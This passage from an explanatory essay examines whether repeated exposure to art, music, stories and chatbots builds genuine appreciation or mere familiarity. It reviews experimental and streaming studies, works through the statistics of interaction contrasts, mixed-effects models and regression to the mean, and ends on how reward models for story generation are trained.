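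3. They rate every interior for attractiveness and innovativeness again.

People had judged each picture 27 times before they gave the second attractiveness rating. The researchers ran the full procedure with both kinds of interior together, then with only one kind per person, and finally with a smaller mixed set.

| Pictures each person rated | Innovative interiors, before and after | Ordinary interiors, before and after |
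|---|---|---|
| 18, both kinds | 2.90, 3.75 | 3.35, 3.32 |
| 9, one kind only | 3.26, 3.77 | 2.96, 3.60 |
| 8, both kinds | 3.06, about 3.98 | 3.15, 3.47 |

(The paper prints 4.98 for the last innovative score, but 3.98 fits its reported effect size much better, so this is probably a misprint.)

Carbon and Leder argue that mere exposure theory would predict a general rise in liking, whereas only the innovative designs gained. But the theory predicts a general rise only if all the designs are equally new to people. Ordinary car interiors resemble ones people have sat in for years, so 27 more encounters should add little. Under the logarithmic rule, familiarity alone would raise liking more for the innovative designs.

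The results from people who saw only one kind of interior don't fit either explanation well. Ordinary interiors gained 0.64 points, so they did have room to benefit from repetition. Innovative interiors gained 0.51, so 25 rounds of close evaluation didn't reveal any special merit in them. Gerger and colleagues conclude that innovation affects attractiveness only when people can compare innovative designs with ordinary ones. The comparison may help people see what is new about a design, which would be a kind of understanding, or it may just make ordinary interiors look duller.

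Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *Design evaluation by combination of repeated evaluation technique*, Carbon, Michael and Leder (2008) had 31 people complete a 25-minute version with eight drawings and also asked them how boring each one was. Boredom with the innovative interiors fell from 3.71 to 3.17. Boredom with the ordinary ones rose from 4.06 to 4.31, but that rise was small enough to be due to chance. Attractiveness ratings did not change reliably in this experiment or in another with 16 people. The innovative designs seem to have held people's interest without becoming better liked.

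In the smaller experiment, the researchers also measured people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Innovative designs produced a stronger response than ordinary ones only after the 25 evaluations. This suggests that the evaluations changed how people reacted to the pictures, but arousal can be pleasant or unpleasant.

In *Predicting Preferences for Innovative Design*, Carbon (2015) compares the technique to a time lapse. On this view, a session of structured evaluation produces judgements that people would otherwise reach only after weeks or months with a product. A direct test would compare ratings made after such a session with ratings from people who had lived with the same products for months. A match would still leave it unclear what the technique measures, because months with a product bring both understanding and familiarity.

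Carbon also reports that after the evaluations, people with flexible attitudes preferred the innovative product, while people with rigid attitudes still preferred the less innovative one. Repetition alone doesn't explain this difference, because everyone had gone through the same procedure. The flexible people may have understood the new design better, or they may just have been more willing to change their ratings.

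The experiment lacks a comparison group that sees each picture as often and for as long, but doesn't evaluate it. These people could instead look for a small dot that sometimes appears in a corner. If they liked the innovative interiors as much afterwards as the people who used the 25 scales, the evaluation would have added nothing to the effect of exposure. The researcher should also take some ratings eight weeks later, since making 27 judgements in a row could bore participants.

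If the people who used the scales gained more, the content of the scales could still be the cause. Several of them, including "appealing", "tasteful" and "pleasant", are close in meaning to "attractive". Someone who has just called an interior tasteful may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. Another group could use only descriptive scales, such as "plain" and "cluttered".

### Kinkade and Millais

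The argument that repeated viewing reveals a painting's quality is also based on unequal gains. In the experiment reported in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013), students liked Thomas Kinkade's paintings less the more often they saw them. According to the University of Leeds' announcement of the study, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, more than 100 Leeds students took part. Partway through classes, one group saw some landscapes by Kinkade and John Everett Millais once and others four or five times. A control group saw none of them. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

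Accounts of the study differ on whether liking for Millais rose. In the announcement, co-author Matthew Kieran says students liked the Millais paintings more after exposure. In their own essay, the researchers say only that the fall in liking for Kinkade "was not the case with the Millais paintings". The paper's introduction reports the fall for the bad paintings but gives no result for the good ones. The cautious reading is that liking for Millais did not fall and may or may not have risen.

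The difference matters because, under the rule Meskin and colleagues propose for spotting bad art, people should also come to like other art more as they see it more. If liking for Millais didn't change, the experiment supports only the part of the rule about bad art, and it leaves open whether these exposures could have raised liking for anything.

Two painters can't represent bad and good art in general. Kinkade and Millais differ in period, colour and style as well as reputation, and any of these might affect how quickly people tire of a picture. The researchers relied on the judgement of three team members to choose the painters. Many critics would agree with that judgement, but that doesn't show that quality caused the fall in liking.

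Recruiting more students wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the effect of exposure varies from painter to painter with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, for reasons unrelated to quality. The difference between two randomly chosen painters would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, however many students rated them. With 20 good and 20 bad painters, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. A difference of 0.4 points would then be strong evidence that the effect of exposure depends on something that differs between the two groups.

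Even with 40 painters, the cause might be the strengthening of first impressions that Mrkva and Van Boven found, rather than quality. According to Cutting (2003), Brickman and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with paintings, where exposure could raise or lower liking depending on whether people's first response was favourable. To test this, a researcher could pick good and bad paintings that people like equally at first. Ratings of the two groups should diverge with continued exposure if people are coming to appreciate quality, but not if exposure only strengthens first impressions.

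### Lasting gains from a few glimpses

Cutting's case that exposure influences liking is based on paintings that are mostly well regarded. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist images. Each pair had one image from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter and patron of the movement, and a similar image by the same artist as the first. To estimate how often people might have seen each image, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

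Adults tended to prefer the more widely published image of each pair. In one class, they did so 57 percent of the time for the 51 pairs in colour, although students in that class recognized fewer than 3 percent of the images. Preferences did not follow judgements of how complex or typically Impressionist the images were. Young children did not tend to prefer the more widely published images, which is what one would expect if adults had absorbed their preferences from the surrounding culture. But children may be worse at judging quality, so this result doesn't rule out that publishers print the better pictures more often.

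Cutting therefore changed the exposures himself. Over 21 lectures, he showed another class the less published image of each pair four times and the more published one once, for about two seconds each time. Twelve to 84 days after the exposures, 116 students chose the image they preferred in each pair. They picked the more published one 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in the earlier class. Its share fell in 41 of 50 pairs, excluding one tie.

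On the bell-curve scale used for the shape preferences, this is a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations. It came from three extra showings, or about six seconds of viewing. That is very little time to discover a painting's merits, so the lasting shift looks much more like familiarity than appreciation. This is some of the best evidence that a gain in liking can last for weeks without being an acquired taste.

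Cutting decided how often each image appeared, but he didn't assign students to the two classes at random. The class that saw no slides had taken the course two years earlier and may have differed in other ways. Still, an ordinary difference in taste between the classes could explain the result only if it favoured the less published image in most pairs. Cutting also took no immediate ratings, so the effect may have grown or shrunk before the test.

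Cutting argues that mere exposure can explain these preferences without quality, but his experiment shows only that exposure can shift preferences between similar paintings by the same artist. Quality could still matter when people compare a masterpiece with a poor painting. Meskin and colleagues designed their study partly because Cutting's images were all of good paintings, and both sets of results could be right.

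### Abstract paintings that gained nothing

Repetition doesn't always change how much people like paintings, even when it would be easy to find individual works that seem to have gained from it. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) recruited 87 people online for a study of 64 abstract paintings. Each person saw a random half of the paintings three times, for three seconds each time, while judging whether the colours were warm or cool. They then rated all 64 from 1 to 5. New and repeated paintings both averaged about 2.85.

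Smith next showed new people the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition. In a group of 82, liking averaged 2.98 for new paintings and 2.97 for repeated ones. The earlier gains had vanished, as one would expect if they were mostly luck. A researcher who looks for appreciation in unequal gains should therefore check whether the works that gained most in one group also gain most in another.

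Another 84 people rated how moving the paintings were. Repetition lowered these ratings from 3.19 to 2.96, a statistically significant fall. Smith had told people that a moving painting could be strange or even ugly, so the question covered more than liking. Perhaps seeing a painting several times makes it less surprising without making it less pleasant. A study that measures only liking would miss that change, and stories in particular may depend on surprise.

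These results don't rule out a mere exposure effect for abstract art. Chinese characters usually show the effect, but in a further experiment with 36 students, five showings raised their average rating only from 3.38 to 3.44, so the procedure may have been too weak or the sample too small. People also gave all these ratings soon after the exposures, when boredom or discounting could have hidden a gain. Cutting spread his showings over a term and waited at least 12 days, which may be one reason he found a change.

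Smith's other experiments suggest that personal associations can cause lasting liking, besides familiarity and appreciation. In one, people reported that 23 percent of the abstract paintings reminded them of something in their own lives. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how moving the paintings were, they rated those 3.36 and the rest 2.36. Music can presumably pick up personal associations too. A listener might like a song more for decades because it played all through a happy summer, even though they have noticed nothing new in it and would be no quicker to take it in.

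The direction of cause is uncertain, since a moving painting might also be more likely to call up memories. When Smith asked people to find a memory for every painting, the paintings were rated lower than those that had brought a memory to mind unprompted. Even so, it would be worth asking people after the final rating whether each work reminds them of a time, place or person. If the gain is confined to works with such associations, it is weak evidence of how a stranger would come to feel about them.

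### Choosing a work again

In all the studies so far, researchers decided what people saw. Streaming records cover far more people over far longer periods, and show what they play when nobody has asked them to. The French streaming service Deezer has published three studies of relistening. All three count playing a song for long enough as interest and skipping it as a lack of interest.

*Discovery Dynamics*, the 2022 study, followed seven albums for two months after their release. It included only the about 125,000 listeners who had encountered at least one of the 124 songs 40 times. Interest, measured as the chance of playing a song for at least 30 seconds, peaked at about the twelfth encounter.

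The fitted curve rises very little before it falls. With the published numbers, the equation gives a chance of about 79 percent at the second encounter, 79.5 percent at the twelfth and 75 percent at the fortieth. The researchers note that the equation doesn't fully match the data, so the real rise may be larger. They also point out that people who encounter a new song 40 times in two months are mostly fans, who have little room to become more interested.

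The study's other curve falls steadily for 30 classic rock albums, but this doesn't show that people have stopped liking the music, since they were still playing albums at least 25 years old. A curve that covers two months of frequent plays mainly measures how quickly people tire of a song. A listener who returns to a song after years away gives better evidence of lasting liking than one who plays it for the tenth time this week, though her return doesn't show whether she likes the song for its merits, its familiarity or the memories it brings back.

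The 2023 study *Ex2Vec* grouped listeners by their total encounters with a newly released song. Interest rose and then fell in every group except the one with the fewest encounters, where it only fell. The grouping partly creates this pattern, because someone who tires of a song after eight encounters ends up in the lowest group as a result, while someone whose interest grows moves into a higher one. The gaps between plays also stayed fairly steady at first and later widened, which is consistent with growing boredom.

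Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, examined about 11 million encounters between 40,600 people and 12,500 songs. Interest peaked at around ten plays. Here too, the group of listeners being averaged changes as the number of plays goes up. If half the listeners always had a 90 percent chance of playing a song through and the other half always had a 50 percent chance, the average would be 70 percent. If the less interested half gave up after three plays, the average would jump to 90 percent, although nobody had come to like the song more. The 2022 study avoided this problem by following only people with 40 encounters, but that left out nearly everyone who wasn't a fan.

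Sguerra and colleagues argue that a high play count is a less reliable sign of liking than streaming services tend to assume. They gave more weight to plays that occurred at counts and intervals at which listeners usually play a song instead of skipping it. With this weighting, the share of songs from people's later listening that appeared in the system's top ten suggestions rose from 2.39 to 2.47 percent. This small improvement supports the view that counting plays discards useful information about when they happened.

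People in the Deezer studies chose their own exposures or accepted what the service offered, so a better test would assign exposures at random and then let people choose. After the eight-week rating, participants could have free access to all 40 songs for a month, in an app without recommendations or automatic play. If they returned to some songs much more than to others they had heard equally often, and a second group returned to the same songs, the difference would have to come from the songs. The songs would still need to be matched for strangeness.

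### Wanting more of something while liking it less

People sometimes return to things they enjoy less and less. Psychologists distinguish wanting something, the drive to seek it out, from liking it, the pleasure it gives. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month.

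The researchers made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for conversations of five to ten minutes. After each conversation, people rated how engaging and how likeable they found the chatbot, from 0 to 100. The analysis covers 37,556 ratings of each quality from 1,996 people.

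In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and risen by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings did not converge in this way, so people hadn't simply become more careless or more generous with every question.

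This is a stronger case of unequal gains than the comparison of Kinkade and Millais. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot, gave everyone the same schedule, and varied mainly one quality. The results show that people tired of that quality, but not that they came to understand the colder versions better, since a chatbot that seems curt at first may simply become familiar. The repetition also differed from hearing one song many times, because every conversation was new and only the chatbot's manner stayed the same. The closest parallel in creative work is an audience that tires of a system's style over many songs or stories.

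Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.92 points per week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more likely to say they intended to seek AI companionship in future, even as these versions' advantage in appeal shrank.

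Returning to a work doesn't prove that someone appreciates it, or even that she still enjoys it as much as she did. The risk of mistaking returns for appreciation is probably smaller with a song than with a chatbot that seems to care about its user, but cliffhangers in serial stories might draw people back much as such a chatbot does. A researcher who offers people free access to the works should also ask them to rate a random selection of the ones they chose. If people keep returning to a story while their ratings of it fall, their returns are poor evidence of appreciation.

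### Testing what people have come to notice

The most direct evidence of appreciation would be that people like a work because of something they have learned to see or hear in it. A reasonable start is to ask listeners, after the final rating, "What do you hear in this song now that you missed at first?" Their answers need checking, given what happened when students explained their taste in posters.

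One check is to ask people who have heard the song only once what they noticed. If they mention the bass line as often as people who have heard the song eight times, repetition didn't reveal the bass line. A stricter check is to change what people say they like. Suppose a listener says she enjoys how the bass line answers the voice. The researcher can play her one version with a different bass line and another with an equally noticeable change to the drums. Any change could spoil a familiar song, so the researcher should compare her ratings of these two versions. If her reason is genuine, she should rate the version with the new bass line lower. People who have never heard the original should rate both versions too, in case the new bass line is worse.

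These checks can show that appreciation exists, but not how large it is. To measure that, the researcher needs people who know what experienced listeners know about the song but haven't had the extra plays. She can write short, neutral notes on the features that experienced listeners mention and give them to a random half of a group of newcomers before they hear the song.

Suppose after eight weeks, experienced listeners rate the song 6, newcomers without notes rate it 4, and newcomers with notes rate it 5. The lasting gain from repeated listening is two points. Notes describing what repetition revealed raise newcomers' ratings by one point, so about half of the gain looks like appreciation. The other point could come from familiarity, personal memories, or things the notes left out.

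Notes can also raise ratings just by making a song seem worth attention. To measure this effect, a third group of newcomers should read equally long notes about features that experienced listeners did not mention. If this group rates the song 4.3, 0.3 of the extra point comes from reading notes of any kind, and the estimate of appreciation falls to 0.7. That figure is probably too low, because a listener may have learned to hear a lot in a song that she can't describe.

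## Analysing the ratings, with a worked example

Here is an invented data set for two songs, A and B, on a liking scale from 1 to 7. Some people had already heard the song eight times, while others were hearing it for the first time. Half of each group rated it on the evening of the last play and half two weeks later. Each person rated one song, once.

| | Rated at once | Rated after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
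| Song A, no earlier plays | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Song A, eight earlier plays | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| **Exposure effect for A** | **1.0** | **0.2** |
| Song B, no earlier plays | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Song B, eight earlier plays | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| **Exposure effect for B** | **0.3** | **0.9** |

People new to the songs like them about equally. After eight plays, A leads by 0.7 on the first evening, but B leads by 0.8 two weeks later.

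### From averages to a verdict

For A, the transient boost is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. For B, it is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, which is negative because the effect grew. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction contrast.

The simple test, which uses only the ratings from people who had heard the song eight times, gives 0.8 for A and −0.7 for B. It measures A's transient boost correctly because the baseline didn't change, but it misses the 0.2 points that remain. For B it is off by 0.1, because new listeners also rated the song slightly higher on the later date.

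Each contrast combines four averages, and each average carries some sampling error. If ratings have a standard deviation of *s* and *n* different people rate in each of the four cells, the standard error of the contrast is

√(4*s*²/*n*) = 2*s*/√*n*.

With *s* = 1.5 and 200 people per cell, the standard error of the transient boost is 0.21. The 95 percent confidence interval for the boost runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 for A and from −1.0 to −0.2 for B, so A's exposure effect shrank over the delay and B's grew. The most likely explanation for B is that boredom on the first evening hid a durable gain, but discounting could have produced the same four averages.

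A standard deviation of 1.5 is realistic. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. The results imply that when people went by their own taste, different people's ratings of the same artwork had a standard deviation of about 1.55.

With 50 people per cell, the standard error doubles to 0.42. B's interval then runs from −1.4 to 0.2, so we can't tell whether the exposure effect grew. A study of that size would detect a true change of 0.6 points less than a third of the time, compared with about 80 percent of the time for a study with 200 per cell. Detecting a change half as large with the same reliability as the larger study would take four times as many people, or 800 per cell.

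To show that an effect faded, a researcher has to test the difference between the immediate and delayed effects. Comparing their significance levels doesn't test that difference, and it can mislead her in a small study. With 50 people per cell, A's immediate effect of 1.0 is statistically significant and its delayed effect of 0.2 is not, but the interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 1.6, so the effect may not have faded.

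The large study also doesn't show that song A's exposure effect has gone. The interval for the remaining 0.2 points runs from −0.1 to 0.5. To call the delayed rating free of the effect, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. Before collecting their data for *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) planned such a test and set the smallest difference of interest. If the smallest exposure effect of interest were 0.3 points, song A would fail the test. Even if the effect had disappeared completely, the researcher would need about 430 people per cell for an 80 percent chance of passing.

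### A model for many people and many works

A fuller study, such as the 40-work protocol, collects many ratings from each person and of each work, so the ratings aren't independent. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, give the example of a cat-food trial that records 56 meals from only seven cats. If one cat dislikes a recipe, eight meals from that cat still show only that one cat dislikes it.

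A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating averages along with how much people and works depart from them. Let *x* be 1 if the person has heard the work eight times and 0 if she hasn't heard it, and let *z* be 1 for a rating after two weeks and 0 for an immediate one. Her rating is

*Y* = (β₀ + *p*₀ + *w*₀) + (β₁ + *p*₁ + *w*₁)*x* + (β₂ + *p*₂ + *w*₂)*z* + (β₃ + *p*₃ + *w*₃)*xz* + *e*.

The β terms are averages over all people and works. The *w* terms are one work's departures from those averages, and the *p* terms are one person's. For an average listener, songs A and B have these values:

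| Term | What it measures | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ + *w*₀ | First-encounter baseline on the first date | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| β₁ + *w*₁ | Immediate exposure effect | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| β₂ + *w*₂ | Change in the baseline over two weeks | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| β₃ + *w*₃ | Change in the exposure effect over two weeks | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The average transient boost is −β₃, and the average durable gain is β₁ + β₃. We can't tell from the model whether that gain is appreciation or familiarity.

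Among the person terms, *p*₀ is high for someone who rates everything generously, *p*₁ is high for someone whose liking rises a lot with repetition, and *p*₂ is low for someone who has become stricter by the second date. The last term, *p*₃, allows the exposure effect to fade faster in some people than in others.

The final term, *e*, is whatever remains. If nobody rates the same work twice, *e* includes private taste, meaning one person's fondness for one work. In the data from Leder and colleagues, private taste accounted for 46 percent of the variation in liking for abstract art, compared with 16 percent for differences in the artworks' general appeal and 23 percent for noise.

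The *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ terms are called random slopes for works, and *w*₃ matters most here. The transient boost averages only 0.1 across A and B, which describes neither song. The standard error of 0.21 is the right one for each song when the question is about these two songs only. For songs in general, the study has just two observations, 0.8 and −0.6, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average boost runs from −8.8 to 9.0, which is wider than the rating scale. As with Kinkade and Millais, recruiting more people would hardly narrow the interval.

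A model without work slopes doesn't account for this problem. Katie Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that results from such an analysis extend to new people only if those people see exactly the same stimuli. That may be enough for someone who wants to know about one album, but not for a developer whose system will write new songs.

Rating more works makes the estimate of the average transient boost more precise. If the true boost varies between works with a standard deviation of 0.5, that variation alone gives the average a standard error of 0.35 with two works and 0.08 with 40.

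Leaving out the slopes can also produce a false result. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 people in which no interaction existed. One of his designs matches a study in which each person rates both heard and unheard works, but on only one date. When the model included a separate baseline for each person but not a separate exposure effect, the analysis showed a false interaction in 17 percent of experiments with four ratings per person per condition, and in 40 percent with 16. Adding the missing slope reduced the rate to about 6 percent. Without that slope, more ratings increased the error because the model treated each one as new evidence about people in general, even though all the ratings came from the same 24 people.

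Which slopes to include depends on the study's design. In the 40-work protocol, each person rates heard and unheard works on every date, and across the group each work appears in every combination of exposure and date. By Barr's rule, both people and works need a slope for the interaction, *p*₃ and *w*₃. The researcher can estimate *p*₃ only if people rate at least two works in each combination, and the protocol only just meets this minimum. If each person rates on one date only, *p*₂ and *p*₃ drop out, but the works still need all their slopes.

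The full model must estimate 20 quantities besides the four averages and the noise: four variances and six correlations for people, and the same number for works. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, warn that fitting such a model may not produce a stable answer. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, add that needless terms can make real effects harder to detect. A reasonable way to simplify the model is to drop the correlations first and keep *p*₃ and *w*₃ for as long as possible. In Barr's simulations, a model with the interaction slope but without the simpler slopes did nearly as well as the full one.

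### When ordinary instability looks like fading

People don't give the same work the same rating every time, even when nothing has happened in between. Several studies have measured how closely people's later judgements match their earlier ones:

| Study | What people judged | Time between | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leder and colleagues | 100 faces | One week | 0.80 |
| Leder and colleagues | 100 abstract artworks | One week | 0.71 |
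| Bruder and colleagues | 330 sung or spoken performances | About one week | 0.49 |

In Bruder and colleagues' study, the 62 listeners' individual correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. All the performances were of the same three pieces, so they were more alike than songs on an album, and similar things are harder to rank the same way twice.

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) reports a much lower figure. People aged 3 to 99 ranked four sets of eight paintings or photographs, then ranked them again two weeks later, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.27. But the paper also reports that images moved by an average of 1.44 places, compared with 2.63 for random rankings. A shift that small normally goes with a correlation of about 0.65, so 0.27 is probably too low. The paper also cites a study in which nine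 adults judged rectangles twice, about five months apart, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

Individual ratings can still change a lot when the correlation is 0.71. The figures from Leder and colleagues imply that the difference between one person's two ratings of the same artwork, made a week apart, has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. On a continuous scale, about one rating in five would drop by a point or more by chance. So a listener who rates a song 6 tonight and 5 next week has given almost no evidence that exposure inflated her first rating.

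Random changes between the first and second ratings cancel out over a large set of works. If the researcher keeps only works with high first ratings, however, their second ratings will tend to be lower because of regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that this effect is more noticeable when the measurements are noisier.

If first ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the two ratings have equal spread and a correlation of *r*, the expected fall in the selected group is

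*s* × (1 − *r*) × *k*,

where *k* is how far the group's first ratings lie above the overall average, in standard deviations. For the top fifth, *k* is 1.40. With an overall average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the top fifth of ratings average 6.1.

| Correlation between ratings | Expected second rating of the top fifth | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.71 | 5.5 | 0.61 |
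| 0.49 | 5.0 | 1.07 |

In this example, nobody has heard anything repeatedly or changed how much they like it. Yet the fall is three-quarters as large as the drop in song A's ratings if we use the correlation for abstract art, and larger if we use the correlation for voices.

Averaging several first ratings before choosing the works reduces the expected fall. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/RTM2* gives code for this version of the calculation. With a correlation of 0.71, averaging two first ratings cuts the expected fall from 0.61 to 0.33. If the same person gives both ratings, though, the second exposes them to the work again.

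It is better to average ratings over people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for spoken and written material, found a reliability of only 0.24 to 0.31 for a single rater's judgements, but 0.74 to 0.81 for averages over raters. Suppose that ratings vary as Leder and colleagues found, and that ten people rate each work and ten new people rate it later. The ratings of the top fifth of works would fall by about 0.40 points through luck alone. With 200 people per work each time, they would fall by about 0.02.

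Correcting for regression to the mean after the fact is risky. A researcher might plot each work's change in rating against its first rating to see whether the best-liked works faded most. With a correlation of 0.71, noise alone gives the fitted line a slope of −0.29, so a work that starts one point higher seems to lose 0.29 points more. A popular correction adds 1 − *r* to the slope, using the correlation observed in the study. Fontanari and Santos (2025) show in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* that this can make a pattern appear where none exists.

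Suppose true liking changes by different amounts for different works, with a standard deviation of one point, but the changes are unrelated to the first ratings. These changes lower the observed correlation from 0.71 to 0.59, so the correction adds 0.41 to a slope of −0.29. The result is 0.12, which wrongly suggests that the best-liked works gained most. Fontanari and Santos recommend comparing the uncorrected slope with the slope that noise alone would produce.

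That requires a separate estimate of the noise, because two ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish noise from real change. One way to get it is to have people rate the work again in the same session, before their liking has had much time to change. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs twice in one sitting, on a scale from 1 to 7. The differences between the two ratings averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.91. Allowing for the possibility that people repeated their first answers from memory raised the standard deviation only to 1.00.

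Asking for ratings many times doesn't work as well. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), average ratings of photographs shifted after the first trial, held steady from the second to the fourth, and became more scattered at the fifth, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a general rise or fall either. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, 144 people rated 20 paintings before and after choosing between pairs of them. The paintings' average ratings before and after correlated 0.92, but overall liking rose from −0.32 to 0.56. The researchers suggest mere exposure as a possible cause. The paintings kept much the same order although most were rated higher the second time, so a baseline from the first encounter is still necessary even when ratings seem stable.

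Having the same people rate a song twice makes the study more precise because their private taste cancels out. If 200 people who had heard a song eight times and 200 who hadn't each rated it on both dates, the contrast would have a standard error of about 0.12 at the noise level from Leder and colleagues, compared with 0.21 if 800 people each rated it once. However, the first rating adds an extra exposure to the song.

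### Ceilings, missing ratings and many works

Well-liked works can seem to gain less from exposure because the scale stops at 7. Suppose song A's baseline had been 6 instead of 4, with the same true exposure effects of 1.0 and 0.2. If underlying liking has a standard deviation of 1.5 and everyone whose liking is above 7 answers 7, the measured effects would be about 0.63 and 0.15. The transient boost, which is the difference between the two effects, would then appear to be about 0.48 instead of 0.8.

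A researcher can detect a ceiling effect by reporting the share of 7s in each cell. If many people chose 7, she can refit the data with a model for ordered categories, which estimates a continuous level of liking and the points on it at which people switch from one rating to the next. The estimates depend on the assumed shape of liking above the ceiling, so it is safer to choose works that few people are likely to rate 7.

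When some people miss the follow-up, a mixed-effects model can still use the ratings they gave before dropping out. Its estimates hold if dropping out depends only on things the model includes, such as earlier ratings, but not if people dropped out because they grew tired of the songs after their last rating.

The researcher can calculate how different the missing people's ratings would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 200 people are due to rate song B two weeks after eight plays, but 40 never do, and the other 160 give it an average of 5.0. The growth in B's exposure effect would disappear only if the missing 40 would have given an average of 2.0, which is hard to believe. It would lose statistical significance if their average would have been about 4.1. The missing ratings could therefore change whether the result is significant, but probably not its direction.

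Testing each work separately produces false alarms. With 40 works and the usual threshold of 0.05, two works on average would show a significant change even if delay changed nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. The Holm method, which Bruder and colleagues used for their comparisons between singing styles, limits this risk. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

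If the study tested 40 works, each *p*-value would have to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. With 200 raters per cell, Song A would pass, with a *p*-value of about 0.0002, but Song B would fail, with one of about 0.005. The researcher could then test B again with new listeners, as the only song in question. If she only wants to know whether the exposure effect fades on average, she needs just one test, of β₃.

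The mixed-effects model also pulls each work's estimate towards the average, more strongly when fewer people have rated it, so works are less likely to reach the top of the list mainly by luck. Suppose the average transient boost is 0.1 and the true values vary between works with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 raters per cell, the model would move A's estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 and B's from −0.6 to −0.5. With 50, it would move them to 0.5 and −0.3.

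### Reading the pattern

In the table, "no effect" means the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. If the interval is too wide to exclude such an effect, the next step is to collect more ratings.

| Result | Possible readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Clear exposure effect at once, little or none later (song A) | A passing boost wore off, or people forgot what they had come to appreciate | Ask what people noticed in the work at both dates |
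| Small effect at once, larger later (song B) | Boredom wore off, people stopped discounting, or they heard the work elsewhere | Add a rating after a few days, compare a group reminded of the plays, and check for outside plays |
| Same effect at both dates | Lasting familiarity, appreciation, or fading that recovery from boredom cancelled out | Add a later date, and give newcomers notes on what experienced listeners noticed |
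| Negative effect at once, none later | Boredom that wore off, perhaps after too many plays close together | Repeat with fewer or more widely spaced plays |
| No effect at either date | Exposure did nothing, or a boost and a penalty cancelled out both times | Try other numbers of exposures |
| Heard and unheard works fall equally | Mood or stricter standards on the later date | Compare the conditions of the two sessions |
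| Only the works with the highest first ratings fall | Regression to the mean, or a ceiling on the first date | Analyse every work, and test the top ones with new raters |
| No average change, but works differ widely | Some works behave like A and others like B, or the spread is noise | Estimate the work slopes, then see whether the same works stand out in a second group |

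## What a reward based on audience feedback should measure

A researcher who finds a pattern like song B's can run another check, but developers who train a system on audience feedback have to decide before training how to score its output. They call this score the reward, and they call a model that predicts people's judgements a reward model.

### Who judges the stories now

Recent reward models for stories learn from language models, paid experts and counts of audience activity. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,133 comparisons between stories written for the same premise. Four language models ranked the stories, then people checked the ranking, or ranked the stories themselves if the models disagreed strongly. The researchers trained their own reward model on about 100,000 other pairs. Language models wrote or labelled stories in most of these, but in about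 6,000 pairs the story with more readers on Douban, a Chinese website, was labelled the better one.

Readership is a poor measure of liking. If Douban put a story on its front page, more people would open it, whether or not they ended up liking it. Xia and colleagues paired stories from the same genre or column and dropped pairs with very few readers, but neither step corrects for promotion.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters judge more than 4,000 pairs of stories, and added pairs on which several language models agreed. Their best reward model chose the same story as the screenwriters in 68.3 percent of 500 test pairs. Though imperfect, the model was useful for training: human judges preferred stories from the system trained with it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for a system trained with a conventional reward model.

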